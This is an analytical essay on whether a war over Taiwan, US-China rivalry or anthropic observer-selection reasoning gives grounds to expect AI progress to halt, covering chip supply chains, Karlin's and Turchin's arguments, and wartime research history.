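# Whether war, great-power rivalry or anthropic reasoning gives grounds to expect AI development to stop without a deliberate pause

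## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Most of the debate about halting artificial intelligence (AI) concerns a deliberate pause, meaning a stop or slowdown that companies or governments choose for its own sake. A smaller number of writers think that events may halt AI first, usually a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims as its territory, and its factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips. A setback is a delay caused by war or some other disaster rather than by a decision to pause, and it may last months or decades.

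Some of these writers add a stranger argument, in which they use the fact that we exist to make a forecast about war. The two arguments often appear in the same essay, and a reader can easily take support for one as support for the other.

### Two separate claims

The causal claim is that war or great-power rivalry could stop AI development by destroying or cutting off the factories, shipping routes, money and skilled people it depends on. People can accept this claim whether they fear AI or think it harmless.

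The anthropic claim is that our existence as observers makes such a setback more likely, or nearer in time, than the ordinary evidence shows. Suppose that advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) would kill everyone. People would then die out early in histories where nothing delays it. On this view, anyone still alive should therefore expect to be in a history where something does delay it, such as a war over Taiwan. "Anthropic" comes from the Greek word for a human being and does not refer to the AI company.

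A line of probability shows where the claims come apart:

P(war sets AI back) = P(war) × P(setback, given war)

The causal claim concerns the chance that a war will set AI back. If the chance of war by some date is 20 per cent, and a war would set AI back three times in four, the chance of a war that sets AI back is 15 per cent. This estimate does not depend on anthropic reasoning. The anthropic claim is that the true figure is higher, for a reason that no study of navies or chip factories could reveal.

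The anthropic claim also takes more premises. Karlin, in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), sets out both claims together, and he attaches the anthropic one to three beliefs: that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he leaves undefined) is inherently dangerous, that it is coming soon, and that alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, is hard and will not happen by default. Drop one of these and the inference loses its footing, while the causal claim stays where it was. The independence runs the other way too, because a war is not the only thing that could delay AI. Karlin's alternative is a pandemic linked to AI and followed by a worldwide taboo on the technology. (A taboo is at least partly a decision, so that case sits on the border with a deliberate pause.)

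### How much of a stop

"Stopping AI" can mean four outcomes with very different consequences. In a slowdown, new systems keep coming, but later than they otherwise would have. In a setback of years, the best systems barely improve while the industry rebuilds, and then progress resumes. A setback of decades implies the loss of more than factories, for instance the people who knew how to run them or the wealth that paid for them. A permanent end means that nobody ever builds advanced AI.

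A setback of years is enough for the causal claim, which does not require AI development to end permanently. If development merely slowed, the claim would be true only in a sense too weak to be interesting. Karlin guesses that a conventional war between the United States and China would delay AGI by perhaps five years, and a nuclear war by several decades. He also raises the possibility of centuries of stagnation afterwards, but his case does not depend on it.

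It is harder to say what the anthropic claim requires, because that depends on how many observers the setback adds. Alexey Turchin, an existential-risk researcher who had already published a version of the argument, made this point in a comment under Karlin's essay. If the reasoning works by counting moments of experience, he wrote, the delayed world has to contain enough of them to outweigh all those before the war. Five years would not be enough; he thought it would take something like a thousand years at the present level of civilisation. Rough arithmetic supports this. With eight billion people alive, a five-year delay adds 40 billion person-years and a thousand-year delay adds eight trillion, compared with about 300 billion in the half-century since 1975.

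A short setback could overcome Turchin's objection if people used the extra years to make AI safe and a long, populous future followed. The additional observers the argument needs would then live after the delay, not during it. Karlin's argument relies on such observer-rich futures, but he also expects a great war to bring dark, conspiratorial politics in which little alignment work gets done, and the two expectations are hard to reconcile. The anthropic claim therefore requires either a very long setback or a short one that people use to make AI safe, and a five-year war delay is not obviously either.

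### What AI progress consumes

Whether an event could cause any of these depends on what AI development needs. The scarcest input is leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced manufacturing processes. *TSMC Risk* (2026), an article in the technology-business newsletter Stratechery, starts from the fact that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced of these chips in Taiwan. TSMC relies on companies in other countries, and Karlin quotes the historian Chris Miller's book *Chip War* on the route a typical chip takes. Engineers in California and Israel design it with American software, using blueprints licensed from a British-based, Japanese-owned firm. Japan supplies the silicon wafers and special gases. The machines that carve the circuits come mainly from five companies, one Dutch, one Japanese and three Californian. The finished chip may go to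 Southeast Asia for packaging and testing, then to China for assembly into a phone or computer. A new leading-edge factory is also extremely expensive, and Karlin says the cost doubles every four years.

Installed chips keep working when the supply of new ones ends. Cutting off Taiwan would therefore stop the world's stock of computing power from growing, or let it shrink slowly as parts fail. Only attacks on data centres or their electricity supply would switch off the computing power that already exists.

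AI development also needs electricity, researchers and capital. A large data centre can draw as much power as a city. The leading companies recruit researchers from all over the world, and Karlin borrows the economist Bryan Caplan's observation that research is one of the few parts of the economy with something close to open borders. According to Karlin, military budgets paid for most advances in computing until the 1980s and private investors have since taken over, which leaves AI exposed to a market crash in a way that the early computer industry was not.

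Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, is only half of what chips buy. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from less of it. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = compute × gain from better algorithms

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that compute triples each year and algorithms become twice as efficient. Effective compute then grows sixfold in one year and 36-fold in two. If the supply of chips were frozen, algorithms alone would still double effective compute every year, so the same 36-fold gain would take a little over five years instead of two. Progress would slow severely but not stop. The slowdown would be worse if the freeze also hurt the search for better algorithms, as it probably would, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods. If algorithms took two years to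 double in efficiency instead of one, the 36-fold gain would take more than ten years. Much of the disagreement over how long a war would delay AI is about how strongly compute and algorithmic progress depend on each other.

Recursive self-improvement could make AI progress depend much less on human researchers, because AI would do so much of the research on its successors that each advance would speed up the next. Karlin's five-year figure applies only if the war comes before AI substantially speeds up AI research. In May 2025 he thought that probably none of the leading companies had reached that point, but that not much time was left before one did.

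### Reasoning from one's own existence

The anthropic claim rests on observer selection, and the usual example comes from the Second World War. Suppose enemy fire hits 100 bombers, 50 in the engines and 50 in the wings. Forty of those hit in the engines crash, but only five of those hit in the wings do, so the engines need armour more. An inspector at the airfield sees only the bombers that return. He counts ten with damaged engines and 45 with damaged wings, and wrongly concludes that the wings need the armour.

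Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer at a certain place and time. It applies the same correction as the inspector's, but the person counting is aboard one of the aircraft instead of outside the sample. *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (Slijepcevic, 2020) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account, in which our position as observers limits what we can sample of the world and anthropic reasoning is an attempt to remove the resulting bias. Philosophers agree that the bias exists, but they have proposed several rules for removing it, and these rules give different answers.

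Under each rule, you imagine that you are a random pick from some group, called your reference class. Suppose a room holds two people and eight dogs, and one of the people has a red hat. If your reference class is people, your chance of having the hat is 1 in 2, but if it is all conscious animals, the chance is 1 in 10. Nothing in the room determines which class is right. *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, an essay critical of Bostrom's framework, argues that the choice is arbitrary and corresponds to nothing physically real. It turns instead to Radford Neal's method, which uses no reference classes. That method works well in small finite cases but runs into difficulty in a sufficiently large multiverse.

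Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the actual observers in your reference class. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person in room 1 on heads, or ten people in rooms 1 to 10, one per room, on tails. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under SSA, heads still has a probability of 1/2, because somebody was going to wake up either way. Then you see that your room is number 1. That was certain on heads and had only a 1 in 10 chance on tails, so the probability of heads rises to 10/11.

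The self-indication assumption (SIA) is a different rule, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers are in your situation. In the same building, ten times as many people wake up in your situation if the coin lands tails, so the probability of tails is 10/11 before you look at the door. Reading the number 1 then brings it back to 1/2. *Quantum Immortality* (James Miller and Turchin, 2024) uses a more extreme version of this case, taken from Bostrom, in which God creates one copy of you on heads and 1,000 on tails. The paper gives the probability of tails as 1/2 if your existence is not new evidence and 1,000/1,001 if it is.

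Both rules count whole observers. The strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) applies SSA to observer-moments instead, which are brief stretches of experience. Suppose only two people exist, one awake for one hour and the other for nine. SSA gives you an even chance of being either. Under SSSA, if each moment lasts an hour, the first person has one moment and the second has nine, so there is a nine in ten chance that your present moment belongs to the second. Karlin relies on SSSA, which is why the length of a setback matters so much to his argument.

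These differences become large when the observers are the whole of humanity. *Why Now?*, a set of personal notes, works through the Doomsday argument, which uses SSA to predict an early end for the human race. You are roughly the 100 billionth human. If there will only be 200 billion humans, the chance of being in the first 100 billion is 1 in 2. If there will be 200 trillion, it is 1 in 2,000. Under SSA, your early position therefore favours the early end by a thousand to one. SIA favours the longer future by the same factor before you take your position into account, so the two effects cancel.

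The best-known application of self-sampling, the Doomsday argument, is a reason to expect fewer people in the future, but Karlin wants a reason to expect humanity to survive. That is grounds for caution about his argument. Miller and Turchin describe their own idea as, in some sense, the Doomsday argument turned around. Karlin admits that philosophers dispute the step and says he will treat it as valid for the sake of the hypothesis.

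### Where the argument came from

The claim that a war over Taiwan would slow AI came before the anthropic argument. In October 2022 the United States sharply tightened its controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, responded in a long comment on the LessWrong post *Analysis: US restricts GPU sales to China*. He thought the controls left China with little to lose and much to gain from destroying TSMC, and that an attempt to invade Taiwan would "set back scaling by years, possibly decades" (scaling means improving AI by training larger models with more compute). His reasons were practical, such as the cost of chip factories and the know-how that exists only in engineers' heads. The same month Alexander Kruel, who posts as XiXiDu, added the anthropic step on Twitter. He argued that if AI would cause extinction but required a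 lot of computing power, people would be more likely to find themselves in histories where computing stays expensive, whether because of cryptocurrency miners buying up the chips, a pandemic or a war over Taiwan. Miller and Turchin quoted Kruel's post in 2024 and credited Gwern with the suggestion that a Taiwan war would pause AI, almost certainly meaning that comment. They also objected to the label "anthropic shadow", which in Bostrom's original sense is the undercounting of past disasters because nobody survives the worst ones to count them. They proposed "future anthropic shadow" for the disputed idea that events which help observers survive a coming danger are more likely now than ordinary evidence suggests. Their own version relies on quantum immortality, the claim that if every quantum outcome occurs in some branch of reality, an observer will always find that they have survived. A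 journal version by Turchin and Miller (2025) followed in *SuperIntelligence – Robotics – Safety & Alignment*. Karlin's essay, which he crossposted to LessWrong as *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* on 21 May 2025, combined the anthropic claim with a detailed account of how a war would start and what it would destroy.

The anthropic claim seems to have had no prominent restatement since then. The causal claim was restated in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post that gives Xi Jinping's age as 72, which places it between June 2025 and June 2026. The post contains no anthropic reasoning. It criticizes AI forecasters for treating a war over Taiwan as something that AI would provoke. It argues that China might well attack for older reasons, before its leaders take advanced AI seriously, and so cut off the compute on which the forecasts depend.

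## The case that a great-power war would stop AI progress

Almost nobody disputes the first step of the causal argument, that a Chinese attack on Taiwan would deprive the world of its main source of leading-edge chips. People disagree about how much more it would take to halt AI. Karlin argues that a combination of losses would do it. In his essay, the world loses the chip factories (fabs) and then the trade that kept them supplied, and armed forces claim most of the remaining chips. Companies can no longer recruit researchers from abroad, and the investors who were funding AI lose their money. The strongest part of his case is probably that one war would cause all these losses at about the same time, because repairing each one requires things lost in the others. To replace a fab, for example, a country needs capital, imported machines and skilled people, and in this war it would be short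 of all three.

### How an AI chip gets made

Whether a war would stop the supply of AI chips or only reduce it depends on where it hits the supply chain.

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia and AMD, mostly in the United States, first design the chip. A fab can keep making an old design for as long as there is demand, so losing the designers would hold back future generations of chips but not stop production of the current one.

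The fab uses light to print the design on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, in a process called lithography. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for leading-edge chips. Losing ASML would eventually stop production of these chips, but machines already in place would run until they needed parts or servicing. The worse effect would be on recovery, since nobody could equip a new leading-edge fab. Materials are a more immediate worry, because a fab uses up Japanese wafers and gases every day. If war cut off those supplies, even an undamaged fab would stop when its stocks ran out.

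A handful of companies can fabricate the most advanced chips, but only TSMC does so at the scale and precision that frontier AI requires, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). The company's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that customers wanted more than it could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC's plants abroad are therefore unlikely to have idle lines that could take over Taiwan's orders.

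An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korean firms make most of it. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, reports that the AI company Anthropic said in its October 2026 filing to go public that it relies heavily for computing power on a few makers of chips and memory, mainly East Asian ones. Karlin mentions South Korea only for its fabs, but memory is a second and arguably better reason for him to worry about the country, because an AI processor is useless without memory even if the factory that made the processor is safe in Arizona.

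The last step is packaging, in which a plant mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base, so close together that they work as one part. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made at TSMC's Arizona fab. Benard and Feith write in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, a May 2026 newspaper article reproduced by the investment firm Cerberus, that such wafers still had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging before anyone could use them. The packaging company Amkor does not expect its planned Arizona site to start production until 2028.

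The scarcest of these inputs sets the limit on output:

finished AI chips = the smallest of (processors printed, processors with memory available, processors that plants can package)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the loss of Taiwan the rest of the world can make 100,000 processors a month, supply memory for 80,000 and package 5,000. It would get only 5,000 finished chips a month, even if the surviving fabs doubled their output. A new fab in Arizona therefore protects the United States less than its size suggests, and Karlin's argument does not depend on the war destroying every fab in the world.

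In a report on possible futures for the Taiwan Strait, Bloomberg Economics (2026) describes a war scenario in which the output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 per cent. That figure covers phones and computers as well as AI hardware, and it assumes that output falls in step with the supply of chips. Stockpiles could make the fall smaller. The fall would be larger if the missing chips turned out to be irreplaceable, like what the report, using a term from supply-chain managers, calls a "golden screw", a part whose absence halts production.

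### What would happen to the fabs

Karlin thinks that each side could have a reason to destroy Taiwan's fabs. The Taiwanese or the Americans might blow them up if the island looked lost, to keep them out of Chinese hands. China might do it if its invasion failed. The next most advanced fabs are in South Korea, and he suggests that a few "North Korean" missiles could destroy those if South Korea refused to redirect its exports. His quotation marks presumably mean that China would let North Korea take the blame. This is the most speculative part of his account, because China would have to want to bring another American ally into the war.

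The report from Bloomberg Economics describes how the fabs could be lost even if nobody targeted them. Taiwan is so crowded that strikes on military targets could hit the fabs by accident. Cyberattacks or cut undersea cables could disable the infrastructure that supplies their power and water. Engineers might not come to work during a siege, and a blockade would stop supplies from arriving and finished chips from leaving.

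Energy is the weak point outsiders raise most often, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in 2026 that disruption to the island's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern and defended the chip industry's resilience (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). The ministry has customers to reassure, so its confidence is weak evidence about how the fabs would fare in a long blockade.

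How long the fabs stay stopped depends heavily on what stops them. A blockade is more plausible than demolition because it could end chip exports within days without anyone deciding to destroy anything, but it is also easier to reverse. If the buildings, machines and engineers survive, production can restart when shipping resumes. Demolition would cause a much longer setback, but someone would have to choose it, and any party that might do so would be destroying something of great value to itself. The plausibility of a blockade is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect the long delay that demolition would cause.

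Trade would suffer in either case. Bloomberg Economics assumes that in a war between the two countries, their trade with each other would fall to zero, America's allies would put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, and ports across East Asia would lose capacity. Karlin expects the world to split into two blocs, each of which would need years to build its own, more basic chip industry.

### Chips, people and money in wartime

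Some fabs would survive, but Karlin expects armed forces to take their output, because by then the combatants would be using hundreds of millions of drones, perhaps a billion. But most drones use cheap, older chips from different production lines, so a drone war would not necessarily consume the chips that AI needs.

The argument is stronger if it starts with older chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* describes China's dominance of the market for these "trailing-edge" chips, and in the Bloomberg war scenario China stops exporting them. The United States and its allies would then quickly need substitutes for weapons, vehicles and hospital equipment. AI companies would compete for the same supplies, because a data centre needs thousands of ordinary chips to control its power and cooling.

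A government could decide that AI was the weapon that would win the war and give it priority, but Karlin doubts that many would. The Second World War sped up the development of computers, but this war would set the United States against an economy about as large as its own, leaving few resources for projects that might fail. He also has a low opinion of the officials who would be in charge. Western governments struggled to increase production of artillery shells for Ukraine, even though the technology was mature by the First World War.

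He also argues that great-power wars reduce migration, so companies can no longer hire the best people from anywhere and progress slows. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick strengthen this argument by reporting that China has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. A complete break between the two countries would therefore split the field roughly in half. Each half would still have many excellent researchers, though, so it's hard to see this loss stopping AI without the other losses.

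The loss of capital could do more to stop AI progress. According to Bloomberg Economics, a war between the United States and China would cost the world about 9.6 per cent of its output in the first year, or $10.6 trillion. The American economy would shrink by 6.6 per cent and the Chinese by 11 per cent. These figures assume that the fighting stays within the Asia-Pacific and remains non-nuclear. Bloomberg Economics adds that American losses could be larger than modelled, because share prices and business investment in the United States depend heavily on optimism about AI. There would be little basis for that optimism with Taiwan's fabs out of action.

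In The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*, Victor Shih, a China specialist at the University of California, says that in the first weeks of a war over Taiwan, cash flow would stop for American chip companies that rely on Taiwanese fabs, and AI companies would be less able to serve their customers. But scarcity would also make every working AI chip more valuable, so a company that already owned a large data centre might find its computing power in great demand. It could earn well from its existing systems and still be unable to raise the money, or buy the hardware, for the next ones.

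### Five years or several decades

Karlin calls his estimate of a five-year delay from a conventional war an intuition. He does not calculate it from the number of fabs lost or from a model of how AI progress depends on compute. He adds that the delay could be longer if the war produced governments more hostile to free markets and to technology in general.

His estimate of several decades for a nuclear war assumes an exchange that wipes out San Francisco and Beijing along with an appreciable share of both countries' people, industry and data centres. It is plausible that this would cause a longer delay than the five years for a conventional war over Taiwan, even if the numbers are guesses. A conventional war would mainly prevent the world from making new chips, while a nuclear exchange would also destroy chips already in use, kill many of the people who know how to use them, and wipe out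 the wealth needed to rebuild.

The five-year figure applies only until AI substantially speeds up AI research. Karlin argues that AI is then in effect reproducing its own workforce, so losing human researchers and private capital matters less and less. He thinks only a nuclear war, or a pandemic that people blamed on AI, could then cause a long delay.

This reasoning covers people and money but leaves out chips. Automated researchers run on chips, so a developer that could buy no new hardware would have a research staff of fixed size. It could make that staff more capable by finding better algorithms. The shortage might hardly matter if each improvement helped it find the next one quickly enough, but it would matter a lot if the search needed many large experiments, which would compete with the automated researchers for the same machines. So a conventional war could still cause a setback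 after Karlin's deadline, depending on how much progress AI could make on a fixed stock of chips, which nobody knows yet.

### A wider war, with China ahead at the end of it

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a 2026 LessWrong post, starts with a larger war and reaches a different conclusion. (The title refers to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI overtakes people within a few years.) In the post, a war over Taiwan joins the existing wars over Ukraine and Iran. Russia and China already coordinate against the United States, which has long wanted to concentrate on Asia but has commitments in Europe and the Middle East. It has even moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf because of the war with Iran. If that war dragged on, China would have an opportunity around 2027, the year by which Xi Jinping wants his armed forces to be able to win a war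 for Taiwan.

The author was most interested in the scenario where China gains control of Taiwan, and asks whether economic warfare could then burst America's AI bubble while China's AI industry became the world's leader by 2030 or earlier. The author presents this as one possible future and does not work out the economics.

This counts against the view that war would halt AI, because the war would change which country leads while development continued. How far it would set back the world's best AI depends on how much it would harm Chinese AI. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, suggests that China already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan's help. Chinese regulators were considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad.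 The article puts the American lead in months but says the gap is hard to measure. If the gap is six months and the war does no harm to Chinese AI, even the complete collapse of the American industry would set the world's best AI back by only six months.

A war would slow China's AI development too. As Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out, China's own chips are less capable, and it has trouble making them in quantity without foreign lithography machines. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had to delay a model in 2025 because it lacked computing power. Some American companies also accuse Chinese ones of training their models on the output of American models, and a laboratory that relied on this method would lose that source of training data. China might therefore lead the world in 2030 with systems well behind what the United States would have had by then without a war.

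A commenter under the post doubted that either country would escape. China is the most important industrial power and the United States is a major buyer of its goods, so an end to trade between them could cause an economic crisis severe enough to hold back AI in both. The commenter added that, before any nuclear exchange, the two sides might disable each other's power grids with cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulse weapons, which burn out electrical equipment. Cyberattacks are the better example, since a pulse strong enough to disable a national grid would probably come from a nuclear explosion high above it. The point about power fills a gap in Karlin's account of a conventional war, in which the supply of new chips fails but existing data centres mostly keep running. Without electricity, those data centres would stop too, in both countries.

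### Governments and think tanks

The argument has spread from blogs to newspapers. Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who heads the defence business of the software company Palantir, set out a version close to Karlin's in the Wall Street Journal. *美國AI命脈緊繫台灣*, a report by the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網), summarises his scenario, in which China blockades Taiwan in 2027 and then invades. By 2028 frontier AI development has halted, data-centre construction has frozen and markets have plunged. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) was a little more cautious, describing a possible "severe slowdown in AI development". Raymond Greene, the top American diplomat in Taipei, told a defence forum that any conflict across the Taiwan Strait would hurt the world economy more than the Second World War did.

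Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who work at research centres in Washington, go further than Karlin by arguing that the setback to American AI could be part of the reason for the war. If China's leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, cutting off its chip supply would be a way to catch up, and the benefit would shrink as TSMC's plants in Arizona became able to work independently. They still expect politics to matter more than AI in any Chinese decision about Taiwan.

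Nearly all of these writers are worried about America's lead. They say much less about whether AI would stop everywhere, so they shouldn't be counted as supporters of the whole causal claim. Several are also advocating policies. Gallagher is calling for faster arms sales to Taiwan, and Benard and Feith were trying to keep the island from becoming a bargaining chip at a summit. These aims give them little reason to discuss how the world might recover, though the engineering supports what they say about dependence on Taiwan.

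### What the argument still has to show

To stop AI progress everywhere, and not only in the United States, a war would have to damage every country that could continue frontier development. A war that left China's grid, fabs and laboratories working would probably not stop it.

The damage would also have to last, because data centres that survive can go on training new systems with the chips they have. An interruption of a few months would do little more than slow AI's growth. The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business* quotes the AI company's share-offering papers as saying that efforts to build enough advanced chipmaking capacity outside Taiwan "remain in early stages" and may not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future. Anthropic therefore expects the effects of a disruption to be prolonged. Companies have legal reasons to list every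 danger they can think of in such documents, so the warning shows that the danger is credible but is weak evidence of how likely it is.

Finally, the case requires that nobody can make up for the lost chips. Samsung and Intel both run advanced fabs outside Taiwan, and Samsung has made graphics chips for Nvidia before. With several years and enough public money, they might replace much of what TSMC had supplied, if ASML could still deliver machines and somebody had solved the packaging problem. Better algorithms are also a substitute, and a naval blockade can't cut them off. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, AI would continue to advance on the remaining chips. Karlin's case for a real halt therefore relies more than it first appears to on the loss of researchers and capital, because those losses would slow the search for better algorithms.

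## The case that war and rivalry speed AI up

In Karlin's account, a war would deprive AI companies of their investors and foreign researchers, and little would take their place. The opposing view is that governments would step in. A government that fears defeat may fund research that investors would reject as unprofitable, to keep the enemy from getting the technology first. It may also drop the rules and budget limits that slow the work in peacetime. Fear of a war can have this effect without any fighting, in which case the chip factories also stay open.

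### What the Second World War did for technology

Before the Second World War, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940, eighteen months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the engineer Vannevar Bush and his colleagues persuaded President Roosevelt to fund a committee on weapons research. In 1941 Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, count more than 2,200 OSRD contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent times.

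Radar is probably the clearest case of a technology that the war sped up. Work on microwave radar had stalled until OSRD set up a large laboratory for it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which drew in researchers from around the country. MIT later claimed that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. MIT was judging its own work, so that figure is probably too high, but Gross and Sampat also conclude that OSRD abruptly advanced the frontier in most of the technologies it funded.

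The example of the atomic bomb is more open to dispute. The economic historian Field argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018) that physics had already come so far that nuclear power would probably have arrived without the war. He points out that Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction less than a year after Pearl Harbor. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bush's committee was already supporting uranium research before the United States entered the war. And even if nuclear power would eventually have arrived in peacetime, the war may have brought it forward by many years. That would be enough to support the view that war and rivalry speed AI up, since that view is also about timing.

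Armed forces also paid for some of the first electronic computers. The US Army ordered ENIAC from the University of Pennsylvania to calculate artillery firing tables. It could do 5,000 additions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 9th*. The Harvard Mark I, another general-purpose machine of the period, could do three, according to DatacenterDynamics' *ENIAC at 75*. But the engineers did not finish ENIAC until February 1946, after the war had ended. Britain's Colossus did help decipher German messages, though its designers built it only for that job.

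ENIAC also cost less than half a million dollars, so the army could order it in 1943 without giving up much else. Betting on frontier AI during a war would be far more expensive.

### Effects that lasted for decades

To measure the long-run effects of the wartime research, Gross and Sampat collected the records of every OSRD contract and matched the resulting patents to the full American patent record. They grouped the patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. In communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is, the share was 45.5 per cent. They then followed patenting in each cluster from 1930 to 1970.

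Before 1940, patenting grew at the same pace in clusters that would receive a lot of OSRD research as in those that would receive little. The two groups diverged after the war. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20 per cent more patenting by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970, relative to its level before the war. The most heavily funded clusters were then producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD research.

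A comparison between places can't show how much the whole country gained, because some of the inventors may have moved from one county to another. So Gross and Sampat also compared the United States with Britain and France. In the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting rose over 50 per cent more in the United States after the war than in the other two countries. The much greater war damage in Britain and France shouldn't explain the difference, because the calculation measures each country's heavily funded fields against its own unfunded ones. This result is good evidence that a wartime government can push invention in a direction it chooses.

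But the lasting gains were slow to arrive. Communications patenting in Middlesex grew nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its prewar level when the war ended, and grew rapidly again only in the 1950s. By 1965 it was more than ten times the prewar level. Someone who expects a war to bring advanced AI within a few years can cite the wartime spike, but most of the lasting growth came too late to support that view.

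OSRD also chose its projects by whether they could help win the current war. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry, for example, because it regarded rockets as weapons for future wars. A government using the same test would develop a better AI model only if it expected the model to be ready before the fighting ended. That is easier to expect of AI in 2026 than it would have been ten years earlier, but the government might still choose a one-year project over a five-year one.

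### Why American factories became less productive

The opposing evidence concerns production. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) estimates that TFP in American manufacturing fell by 1.40 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941. By 1948 manufacturing was therefore about 9 per cent less productive than when the country entered the war.

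His method subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output, giving capital a weight of 0.3 and labour a weight of 0.7:

TFP growth = output growth − (0.3 × capital growth) − (0.7 × labour growth)

Output grew by 1.98 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, labour by 1.94 per cent and capital by 6.75 per cent. The inputs account for 3.38 points of growth, so total factor productivity (TFP) fell by 1.40 per cent a year. Field's 2018 estimate was a fall of only 0.55 per cent a year, because he counted only privately owned capital. The fall became larger when he included the many factories the government had built. TFP falls in both estimates, which is some reason to trust the direction of the change more than its size.

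Field blames the decline mainly on sudden changes in what factories made. Ships, aircraft and similar equipment rose from 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 per cent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 per cent by 1948. Workers became very good at building particular bombers and cargo ships, but most of that skill had little use after orders for those models stopped in 1945. The war also delayed civilian products. Commercial television debuted at the New York World's Fair in 1939, but the government banned the production of sets from April 1942 to August 1945.

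The measured fall in US manufacturing productivity depends heavily on the years compared. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) uses those two years because both were close to peacetime; barely 5 per cent of America's defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941. The fall looks steeper during the war itself, at 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, but that figure is less reliable. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, its higher price was not inflation, and factories were producing more than the figure suggests. Since the government was the only buyer, there is no market price to show whether it was worth that much.

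Some economists still think the war made industry more productive. Robert Gordon argues that companies kept what they had learned about efficient production, because people do not forget. Field presents this argument and rejects it. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, largely accepts Field's account but suggests that success in the war made engineers more confident and managers more willing to invest in engineers' ideas. His case study is his father, a rubber chemist who filed 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. None of the later patents seemed to depend on anything specific his father had learned in wartime. Rockoff admits that a growing laboratory probably explains most of the increase, so the case is weak evidence that the war made engineers more confident.

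Both findings could be true, because Gross and Sampat measure invention in the fields that the government favoured, while Field measures how efficiently manufacturing as a whole turned inputs into goods. A war can speed up the development of radar while making the average factory less efficient. AI depends on both kinds of progress, because it needs research for new algorithms and factories for compute. Gordon's point fits algorithms better than shipyards, since a better way to train a model is still useful after the war. Chip production looks more like the industry Field describes, in which a sudden change of suppliers and products would waste much effort.

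### Drones in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine has sped up the military use of AI. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers on both sides have added software that recognises a target and steers the drone towards it for the last part of the flight. Other software helps soldiers find targets in drone footage. Developers can train their software on that footage, and soldiers can tell them within days what failed.

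The war has been especially effective at getting armies to adopt existing technology, since an army under attack has a strong reason to adopt it quickly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) cites Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, as saying that AI's effect on the armed forces depends less on the technology than on how well they absorb it.

This is weak evidence about frontier models. A targeting program has a narrow task and can run on a small, cheap processor inside the drone. A frontier model has to handle almost any intellectual task, and training one takes a data centre full of advanced chips. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, also distinguish specialised systems, which are already changing warfare, from general ones capable of broad cognitive work. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has become a leading developer of general models during the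 war, but neither had the chips or the capital to begin with, so this is also weak evidence about what the United States or China would do.

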